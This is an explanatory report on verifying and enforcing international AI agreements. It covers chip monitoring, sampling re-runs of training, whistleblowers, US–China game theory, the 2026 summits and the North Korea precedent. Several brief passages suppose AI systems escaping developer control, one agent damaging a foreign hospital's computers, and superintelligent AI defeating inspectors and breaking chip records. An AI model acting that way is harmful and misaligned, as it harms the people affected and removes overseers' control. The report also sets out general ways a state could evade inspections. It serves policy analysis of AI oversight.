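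Without reading any code, inspectors can also limit what chips can do. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Existing networking equipment would probably be enough, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this too would take less than a year. However, the limit could block legitimate work with images and video, and it would become useless if researchers learned to train large models with much less communication, which they are actively trying to do.

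**Security features inside chips** would give the most detailed view. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of the models, code and data the chip processed. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed test on secret material and see only the result. UK AISI has already tried safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

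These features are probably too weak to stop a capable state. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, so they may have to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart expect that designing and testing more secure chips would take at least two years, and that it would take more than another year for the new chips to make up a large share of those in use.

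**Separate monitoring devices** avoid some of this trouble. Both sides can examine a simple device before anyone attaches it to a chip, and it can work with chips already in use. A *network tap* copies a sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Capturing all the traffic would require redesigning some of the hardware that connects the chips. An *analogue sensor* measures things like power use and temperature, which inspectors can use to estimate how hard the chips have been working. These sensors are simpler than network taps but less precise, and inspectors might need millions of them.

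A more ambitious version puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could check the chip's work and block forbidden operations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a basic version that reports location would take one to two years to develop, and a year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. They estimate two to five years for the full design.

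**Re-running samples of training** tests whether a declaration is true. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points in training, along with the data and settings. The inspector picks some segments at random, repeats them on trusted computers, and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If 2% of the segments in a training record are false, an inspector who re-runs 100 random segments has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of picking at least one false segment, so checking a small part of a very long record can be enough.

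Inspectors need computers that both sides trust, and nobody has built a cluster that would satisfy two hostile states. They also have to tell whether a mismatch comes from a false record or from the small differences that appear when different machines repeat the same calculation. Researchers are still looking for tests that would catch a record forged to pass this check. Scher and Thiergart give a range of one to five years, which reflects how much of this is still research.

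Re-running also can't detect work that the developer didn't declare. To find it, inspectors would compare the total work they have confirmed with what the chips could have done. A cluster of 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 10% equals 5,000 chips working full time, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues call large-scale. Honest developers also leave gaps, for example because chips sometimes repeat calculations to save memory.

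### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A *whistleblower programme* would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and report a false statement anonymously. It might also offer them rewards or asylum. In *interviews*, inspectors choose what to ask, and people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the cooperation of the state being checked.

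None of these methods needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start within a year. It is uncertain how well they would work, and they may fail if a state entrusts a secret project to a few loyal people and watches them closely. As AI models take over more of the engineering, a project may also need fewer people who could expose it, although somebody would still have to run it and maintain the data centre.

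### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods into six *layers*: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors combined with re-running, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to let inspectors answer all four of their questions, so that if one fails they can still detect the violation with another. Baker and colleagues treat satellites and ordinary inspections as supplements, because a violator could get round them even if inspectors used them well.

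The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long it would take to design and introduce some of these methods.

| Method | What it still needs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Administration and cooperation from owners | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Already in use | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Access | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Access and legal protection | Under 1 year |
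| Slow connections between groups of chips | Some engineering, and access | Under 1 year |
| Sensors attached to chips | Engineering and mass production | 1–3 years |
| Confidential tests on secure chips | Stronger security, perhaps new chips | 1–4 years |
| Chips that report their location | Engineering and better-protected keys | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of training | Research and trusted computers | 1–5 years |
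| Sealed monitoring processors | Research and mass production | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these figures and that their assumptions are very optimistic. They assume that governments care about AI risk as much as the United States cared about terrorism after 11 September 2001. Their estimates are counted from the start of a serious effort, so they do not get shorter just because two years have passed.

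The division between ready and unready methods remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones that treaties need most were still in research and development in April 2026. These include meters inside chips that count their calculations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into hardware.

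### How much several checks add

Several weak checks can together catch most violations. Suppose five independent checks each catch 40% of violations. Each misses 60%, so the chance that all five miss a given violation is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At least one check therefore catches about 92% of violations.

This depends on the checks failing independently. If a state can limit a project to a small, loyal group, for example, it may defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and its rival's spies at once. In the next table, each check still catches 40% of violations overall, but some violations are hidden from all five.

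| Violations hidden from every check | Chance that each check catches any other violation | Chance that at least one of the five catches a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 50% | 78% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% |

In the last row, the four extra checks add nothing. An inspector who looked only at each check's success rate could not tell which row applied. To find out, governments would have to test the parts and also let skilled teams try to defeat the whole system.

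Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is plausible for a power sensor and a whistleblower but less convincing for the search for hidden clusters. Chips that refuse forbidden work would make hidden clusters useless, but only after inspectors had found the factories and perhaps the older chips, which they would rely on people and satellites to do. In other cases the layers help one another. Tampering with a chip's design takes skilled people, any of whom might talk.

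The five checks must also cover the same kind of violation. If all five examine known data centres but only one also looks for hidden ones, a violator who builds in secret faces a 40% chance of discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that researchers had paid more attention to controlling known sites than to finding hidden capacity or tracking new chips.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of five independent checks wrongly reports a violation in 5% of inspections, at least one will do so in about 23% of inspections.

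### A target that shrinks

Inspectors need to look for smaller training runs each year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the capability of a training run of 10^26 calculations three years later with about 4 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 27). An inspection system that took three years to build and was designed to detect only runs above 10^26 would miss the smaller run.

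Suppose the original run needed 27,000 H100s for a few months. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, that many chips would draw about 35 megawatts, which satellites could easily detect. A year later, 9,000 chips drawing 12 megawatts could do the same work in the same time. After two years it would take 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt limit, and after three years only 1,000 chips. Newer chips would use even less electricity, because computing power per watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so inspectors cannot safely ignore a site just because it is too small to train a large model by itself.

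The trend may slow, or it may speed up if AI takes over more of the research. Which clusters states need to inspect also depends on the agreement's purpose. If they only want to watch the most capable models of the day, they can keep looking for the largest clusters, because better methods also help developers with a lot of compute. If they want to keep a particular capability out of everyone's hands, they have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues, like Toner, do not think this can work indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

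Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first method to fail as the threshold falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are so many of them. Monitoring known chips holds up better, since inspectors watch every chip regardless of how many are needed to break the rule. If this monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to the whole site, which would be reliable but would also stop all the permitted work.

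Tracking new chips would also remain practical while so few factories can make them. If tracking worked well, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But factories keep selling chips, so inspectors will have more to find later for every year that passes without a register.

Scher and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about superintelligent AI, and think it is probably futile to design a verification system now that could withstand it. Today the strongest attack that security planners prepare for might involve 1,000 skilled people and $1 billion. If AI models matched human experts, a state might use the equivalent of 100,000 experts to try to defeat the inspectors. More advanced systems might break the codes that protect a chip's records, or find ways to make powerful chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. AI could help the inspectors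 too, but they could not quickly replace monitoring equipment built into millions of chips. If Scher and Thiergart are right, states need a working agreement before AI becomes superintelligent.

### Which comes first, verification or an agreement?

Verification equipment has few customers until states agree to limits that need checking. Chip makers gain little from adding it, since buyers mostly want speed, and stronger security can slow a chip or delay its release. But states are reluctant to agree to limits they have no good way to check. Baker and colleagues report that both American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be backing away from stricter rules as each country tried not to fall behind the other.

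Funding has been small as a result. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of the specific research problems they list. They noted two exceptions. One was $4.1 million in grants in 2024, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips, for sealed monitoring processors and similar devices. The other was an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for governance mechanisms in hardware.

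Scher and Thiergart argue that building verification first could help bring an agreement about. They say this has happened before, citing a study of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The argument fits the race models. If a government holds back from an agreement mainly because it fears its rival would cheat, a reliable way to catch cheating removes part of the reason to race, though it would not persuade a government that simply wants to win.

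An agreement could also come before better tools for checking it. After a frightening incident, two governments might agree within weeks to monitor only the few largest data centres, using the inspectors, satellites and spies they already have. They would then have a strong reason to pay for better tools, and far more money than researchers have today. On this view, spending today's small budgets on elaborate hardware is a mistake.

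That is a good reason to prepare the simple methods now, for example by agreeing on how inspectors would count chips and practising it, but a weaker reason to put off everything else. More money can do little to speed up the replacement of old chips, and a crude agreement may not last the two to five years that a sealed monitoring processor could take. The falling compute requirement would also make the largest data centres a poorer guide to what a rival can do.

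Verification tools may be useful even before there is a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries. Baker and colleagues point out that if it could check how foreign buyers use the chips, it might replace some of those bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. Domestic regulators could use many of the same tools, and AI companies could test them voluntarily. Under the White House Accord, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who will have to find out whether a company's account of its training is true. These audits would be a useful trial of verification in a much less hostile setting than a treaty.

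Building the tools early also carries a risk, because equipment that checks compliance can be used for spying or coercion. A government that could remotely disable a rival's chips might do so in a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to large clusters, let both sides examine the equipment, and require several parties to approve any decision to switch chips off.

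## Why rivals struggle to agree: bargaining and the fear of cheating

Inspectors have nothing to check until governments agree on a limit. Two governments can fail to agree even when both would prefer mutual restraint to an open race, because each may fear that the other will cheat and they may want different terms.

### Two games

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to race towards a dangerous AI capability or hold back. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

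| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In a *stag hunt*, both states like mutual restraint best. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag only if everybody stays at his post, but any hunter can leave to catch a rabbit for himself.

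| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 and the 3 have changed places, so A now wants to do whatever B does. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B will too. But if being left behind is a disaster, scored as −10 instead of 0, A has to be about 85% sure that B will hold back.

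Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt and argues that the fear of being exploited does the most to keep states from cooperating. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Suspicion also grows in a stag hunt, because a hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to leave first.

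### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the winner of an AI race could control its AI and use it to dominate the loser. They are in a stag hunt if they think very capable AI would escape control no matter who built it, because winning would then be worse than mutual restraint. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. A president who believed that would have little reason to build one first.

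American officials have mostly talked about the danger of losing. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports remarks made in June by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. In September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). These remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also fit a stag hunt in which being left behind is a disaster. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether Bessent prefers an American victory to restraint by both sides.

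Officials may never consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He recommended building. A debate about AI that compares only an American victory with a Chinese one also leaves out the possibility that both countries hold back.

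The two states may also rank the possible outcomes differently. If B would race whatever A did, A will race too, even if mutual restraint is A's first choice. A cannot rely on what B says it prefers, because a government that plans to race has an incentive to say it would rather not.

If both states think an open race is worse than being left behind, they are playing *Chicken*. In this game, a state that is sure its rival will race holds back alone. This offers limited reassurance, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what.

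A state that could survive a rival's cheating can afford to wait to see what the rival does. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, which had strong neighbours, wanted to intervene early. For AI, well-defended power grids and hospital networks would give a country some of Britain's security. Protective technologies can therefore make agreements easier to reach and limit the harm if none is reached.

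### How quickly inspectors must find cheating

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both sides race. But states deal with each other for years, and a state that discovers cheating can respond by racing too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth R a month to each state. A cheater gets T a month until the other side finds out, after which both race openly and get P a month. States care less about the future than the present, so each month's payoff counts for only d times as much as the previous month's, where d is the *discount factor*.

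Permanent restraint is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If it takes k months to discover the cheating, the cheater gets T for k months and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the first table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9, inspectors must find cheating within about six and a half months. They have less time when the violation is more tempting. If T rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes three quarters and the limit falls to about 2.7 months.

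A government with a monthly discount factor (d) of 0.9 is impatient, giving a payoff a year away only 28% of the weight of one today. If d is 0.97, the two limits are about 23 months and 9 months. Elections and a belief that AI will soon change everything both make governments impatient.

Inspectors cannot promise to find a violation by a particular date. If they have the same chance of finding it each month, and d is 0.9, that chance must be at least 11% when T is 5 and 33% when T is 9. Several of the simpler checks that governments could introduce within a year might together reach 11%, at least for large, known data centres. Nobody knows what the chance would be for a hidden one.

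This calculation assumes that the other side can take away the cheater's advantage once it discovers the cheating. The assumption fails if *breakout time*, the time a violator needs to turn a violation into a decisive advantage, is shorter than the detection time. Suppose inspectors need six months to detect cheating, just within the limit of six and a half, but a cheater can break out in four. The cheater gets 5 a month for those four months and 8 a month permanently after that. Both are more than the 3 a month it would get from restraint, so cheating is the better choice at any discount factor. Patience, which normally makes a state easier to keep honest, here makes cheating more attractive because the biggest payoff comes later.

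The other side therefore has to detect cheating early enough to respond before breakout. In Gan's model of an AI race, the leading laboratory makes the second half of its progress in three months. A secret project with fewer chips would be slower, but if its research speeds up in a similar way, inspectors who were fast enough at the beginning of an agreement may be too slow later. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads in AI rarely last, breakout may never come, and the six and a half months would still apply.

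### Bargaining over the terms

In the two tables, "hold back" is a single option, but there are many ways to hold back. The United States and China could each freeze their computing power at its present level, which would preserve the American advantage. They could accept equal limits, which would remove it. Or they could leave computing power alone and limit only the largest training runs. Both countries might prefer any of these to a race and still disagree about which to choose.

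Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states begins as a bargaining problem and then becomes an enforcement problem. While bargaining, each side may hold out in the hope that the other will concede, and each has reason to bluff about the worst terms it would accept.

Earlier theorists emphasised that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they have more to lose from retaliation. For example, neither superpower shot down the other's spy satellites, perhaps because each risked losing its own. Fearon accepts that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce, but he shows that it also makes states bargain harder.

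In the first table, each state loses 2 for every month without an agreement, the difference between 3 and 1. Suppose a state could get better terms, worth an extra 0.5 a month, by holding out for six months. It would lose 12 by waiting. If the agreement lasts a year, the better terms add only 6, so the state does better to sign now. If the agreement lasts ten years, they add 60, so the state holds out. (This ignores discounting, which would shrink the 60 most.) If both states reason this way, they may race for years while they argue about an agreement that both want.

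Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does. The dispute over the Baruch Plan of 1946, for instance, was partly about whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after international controls were in place.

A short, renewable agreement would lower the stakes of the bargaining. But it would also give each side less to lose by cheating, especially near the end of its term.

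### Promises that a stronger state may not keep

States can also fail to agree because they expect their relative power to change. Suppose China is behind in AI but expects to catch up within five years, partly by making better chips. Even if it sincerely promises to respect a limit now, it will have less to fear from an open race five years later.

In the calculation above, this raises P. If P goes from 1 to 2.5 while T stays at 5 and R at 3, inspectors must find cheating within about two months instead of six and a half. If P rises above 3, China no longer needs to cheat, because it would do better by leaving the agreement openly. American leaders can foresee this, so they may prefer to race while they are ahead. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a promise that the rising state cannot make believable.

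Inspection does not solve this problem, because at first there is no violation to find. As Jervis says, even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. States could agree in advance to adjust the limits as their strength changes, but they would have to bargain over those adjustments too.

A change of government can have the same effect as a change in the balance of power, since leaders cannot bind their successors. The Biden administration published a major rule on exports of AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese negotiator would also have to ask how long an American promise would last.

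Experts disagree about whether power is really shifting. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. According to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China would see a freeze as giving up just before it draws level, and the United States would see a looser limit as giving away its lead.

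### Inspection can give away too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that another obstacle is the information inspections reveal. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack that state. They use this problem to explain why arms control failed in several periods, including during the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's government had reason to fear that whatever inspectors learned about its defences would reach its enemies.

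With AI, the rival might also copy what it sees. Someone who steals a finished model gets most of the benefit of training it at almost none of the cost. A rival could also use a map of a country's data centres to choose targets for an attack.

The earlier calculation can include this danger as a monthly loss from exposure, L, which a state incurs while it lets inspectors in, whether or not it cheats. With d at 0.9 and the payoffs from the first table, a state gains nothing by cheating if 0.9^k ≥ 2/(4 − L). The detection times and exposure losses below are invented.

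| Type of inspection | Months to find cheating | Monthly cost of exposure | Longest detection time that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 12 | 0 | 6.6 months |
| Counting chips and sampling their work | 5 | 0.5 | 5.3 months |
| Reading all code and models | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 months |

Only the moderate inspection works. Satellites find cheating too slowly. Reading everything is fast, but it leaves the agreement worth only 1.2 a month, against 1 in an open race, so a state has almost nothing to lose by cheating. If the moderate inspection's exposure cost were 1 instead of 0.5, inspectors would have to find cheating within 3.8 months. They need five months, so no type of inspection in the table would work.

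According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential models and training. The institute also thinks the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate the industry at home, and concludes that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both countries. Tests that reveal only a result would at least expose less confidential information.

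### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in late September. Afterwards the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

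The United States and China gave little detail about what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, a week before another meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech on US-China relations that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

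Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited by The Vanguard USA. The rule also extended licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's expected starting date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

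Jervis's *security dilemma* helps explain how the two governments could see this rule differently. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and its leaders often fail to notice. In 1949 an American senator and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed that no country had reason to fear the new NATO alliance unless it was planning an attack. Anyone who thinks like that will take an objection as proof of bad intentions. American officials regard the chip rule as closing a loophole, but Chinese officials may see it as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind.

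As a side effect, the rule may help inspectors if the two countries ever agree to limit computing power. Exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and inspectors would want much the same information.

The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use it. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, if both sides interpret it as Bessent does.

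Bessent's own account of the agreement is ambiguous. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the first might cover a drone strike on one vehicle while the second might not. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but may do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A rival would find this very hard to detect.

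Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he called for care with a technology he considered almost completely good. Xi wanted the countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents these public positions as contrasting approaches, but the contrast may be smaller in practice. China gives up little by calling for cooperation as long as nobody asks it to open its data centres, and Trump's objection to global rules still allows for a deal between two countries.

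In fact, he announced one on 20 November. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, adding that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. At the end of November there was still no public text. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

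### Building trust in small steps

A *confidence-building measure* is a limited step that lets rivals show they can keep a promise, or helps them avoid misreading each other. Jervis, borrowing from the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why splitting a large bargain into small ones can help. Suppose a bargain is worth 20 to each side if both keep it, and 30 to a side that cheats while the other keeps it. Cheating then brings an extra 10. If they split the bargain into ten equal steps, cheating on the first brings an extra 1 and puts the other nine steps, worth 18, at risk. A side that cheats on the last step has no later steps to lose, so the method works best if neither side knows which step will be the last.

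A hotline is a very small step that limits nobody's weapons or models, but it lets a government explain an accident before the other side retaliates. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and damages computers in a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might reasonably take this for an attack. A quick warning with technical details could help them stop the agent and might persuade them that nobody had sent it.

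*Incident notices* make such calls routine. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. In the United States, state laws still impose the duty to report incidents, so the federal government may lack the information it is supposed to pass on.

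The two governments also have to bargain over the threshold. Triolo thinks an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would give each side more chances to see whether the other is honest, but also reveal more about each country's technology and weaknesses. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

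Exchanging testing practices is a bigger step, because each side learns what the other considers dangerous and how it tests for those dangers. Engineers can explain how they test a model without handing it over. If the two countries later want to ban the release of models that fail a certain test, they will already have discussed what makes a good test. But someone who knows exactly how a rival tests for a dangerous ability also has a better idea of how to hide it.

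These steps are weak evidence of how a state would behave if cheating offered a decisive advantage. A government might report every accident honestly for ten years and still break a limit on training when it saw a chance to win.

### Is this as much as the relationship can bear?

McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about risk. November's events mostly support them. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the summit, and neither country accepted a limit on the AI models it may build.

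The opposing view is that fear of a shared danger can change what is politically possible. Chatham House thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only in a crisis, once inaction is plainly worse than coordination. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, is a precedent. Trump's language also changed quickly. He was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but in November, after a series of technical outages in the United States, he announced joint guardrails.

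So far, though, only the language has changed, and leaders can reverse a spoken promise as easily as they made it. Better evidence would be a written text that defines a violation, or an inspection that one side allowed but could have refused. By that standard, McGuire's estimate fits the record of 2026 better. It is less reliable as a forecast, since a serious accident could change both leaders' incentives within days.

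An AI incident could make the two countries more or less willing to cooperate, depending on what it made them fear. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged both countries, both might conclude that winning the race mattered less than they had thought, which would move them towards a stag hunt. If the same damage looked like a Chinese or American attack, each would become more afraid of falling behind. Bessent already describes America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the first hours after an incident, the two governments may not know whether it was a loss of control or an attack, and a working incident channel would let them find out before they responded.

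## What happens after a violation is found

Inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot make it costly. In a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that the debate about a nuclear test ban had concentrated on finding violations and neglected what would follow. A government that expects others to catch it will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", in words quoted by Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*

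Iklé gave several reasons why a violator might hope to escape punishment. The injured country may have other plans that a confrontation would endanger, so it has a motive to doubt the evidence. World opinion does little because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions frighten cautious violators more than adventurous ones. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he had also distinguished two kinds of military response. The injured country can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or it can go further and leave the violator worse off. If it does only the first, the violator risks very little by cheating.

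The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of how much this matters. Cheating was worth 5 a month until discovery, restraint 3 and an open race 1, and the other side always responded. Suppose instead that it responds with probability q, and otherwise lets the cheating continue. If inspectors take k months to find the violation and the monthly discount factor is 0.9, cheating doesn't pay as long as

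q × 0.9^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

To be deterred by an open race, Iklé's first kind of response, the violator must think it at least 50% likely, even if inspectors find the violation at once. If they take three months, the figure rises to 69%. If the injured side could instead reduce the violator's payoff to −5 a month, a 27% chance would be enough. But a harsh response also requires the injured side to spend more on defence and risk a fiercer arms race, so the violator may doubt that it will come.

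### From suspicion to penalty

A government that suspects a violation has to prove it, establish who was responsible, agree on a response with its partners, and keep a penalty in place long enough to have an effect.

Efforts to prove a violation can stall because the best evidence is secret. A government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the source, but if it withholds the message, other countries have to take its word. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to accept it and join in imposing penalties.

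Responsibility is easy to establish when the forbidden computers are in a government's own laboratory, but harder when a company has rented them abroad through intermediaries or when the violation is a covert attack. Karl Mueller makes this last point about cyberattacks and sabotage in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

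Partners may also not feel threatened by a violation. According to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the nuclear treaty showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. Even a committed enforcer sometimes keeps quiet about a violation. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an agreement, because other members learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Enforcers who understand this publicise only some violations.

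### North Korea leaves the nuclear treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons, but it did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites in February 1993. Instead of agreeing, North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty.

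The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. The United States pressed for sanctions the following year and drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, though an attack might have started a war that devastated Seoul. In October 1994 the two countries made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with an instrumental role in North Korea's decisions.

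The freeze held for about eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council again in February, but China opposed penalties. The Council did not impose major sanctions until 14 October 2006, 44 months after the second referral and five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The sanctions could not remove North Korea's knowledge of how to build a bomb.

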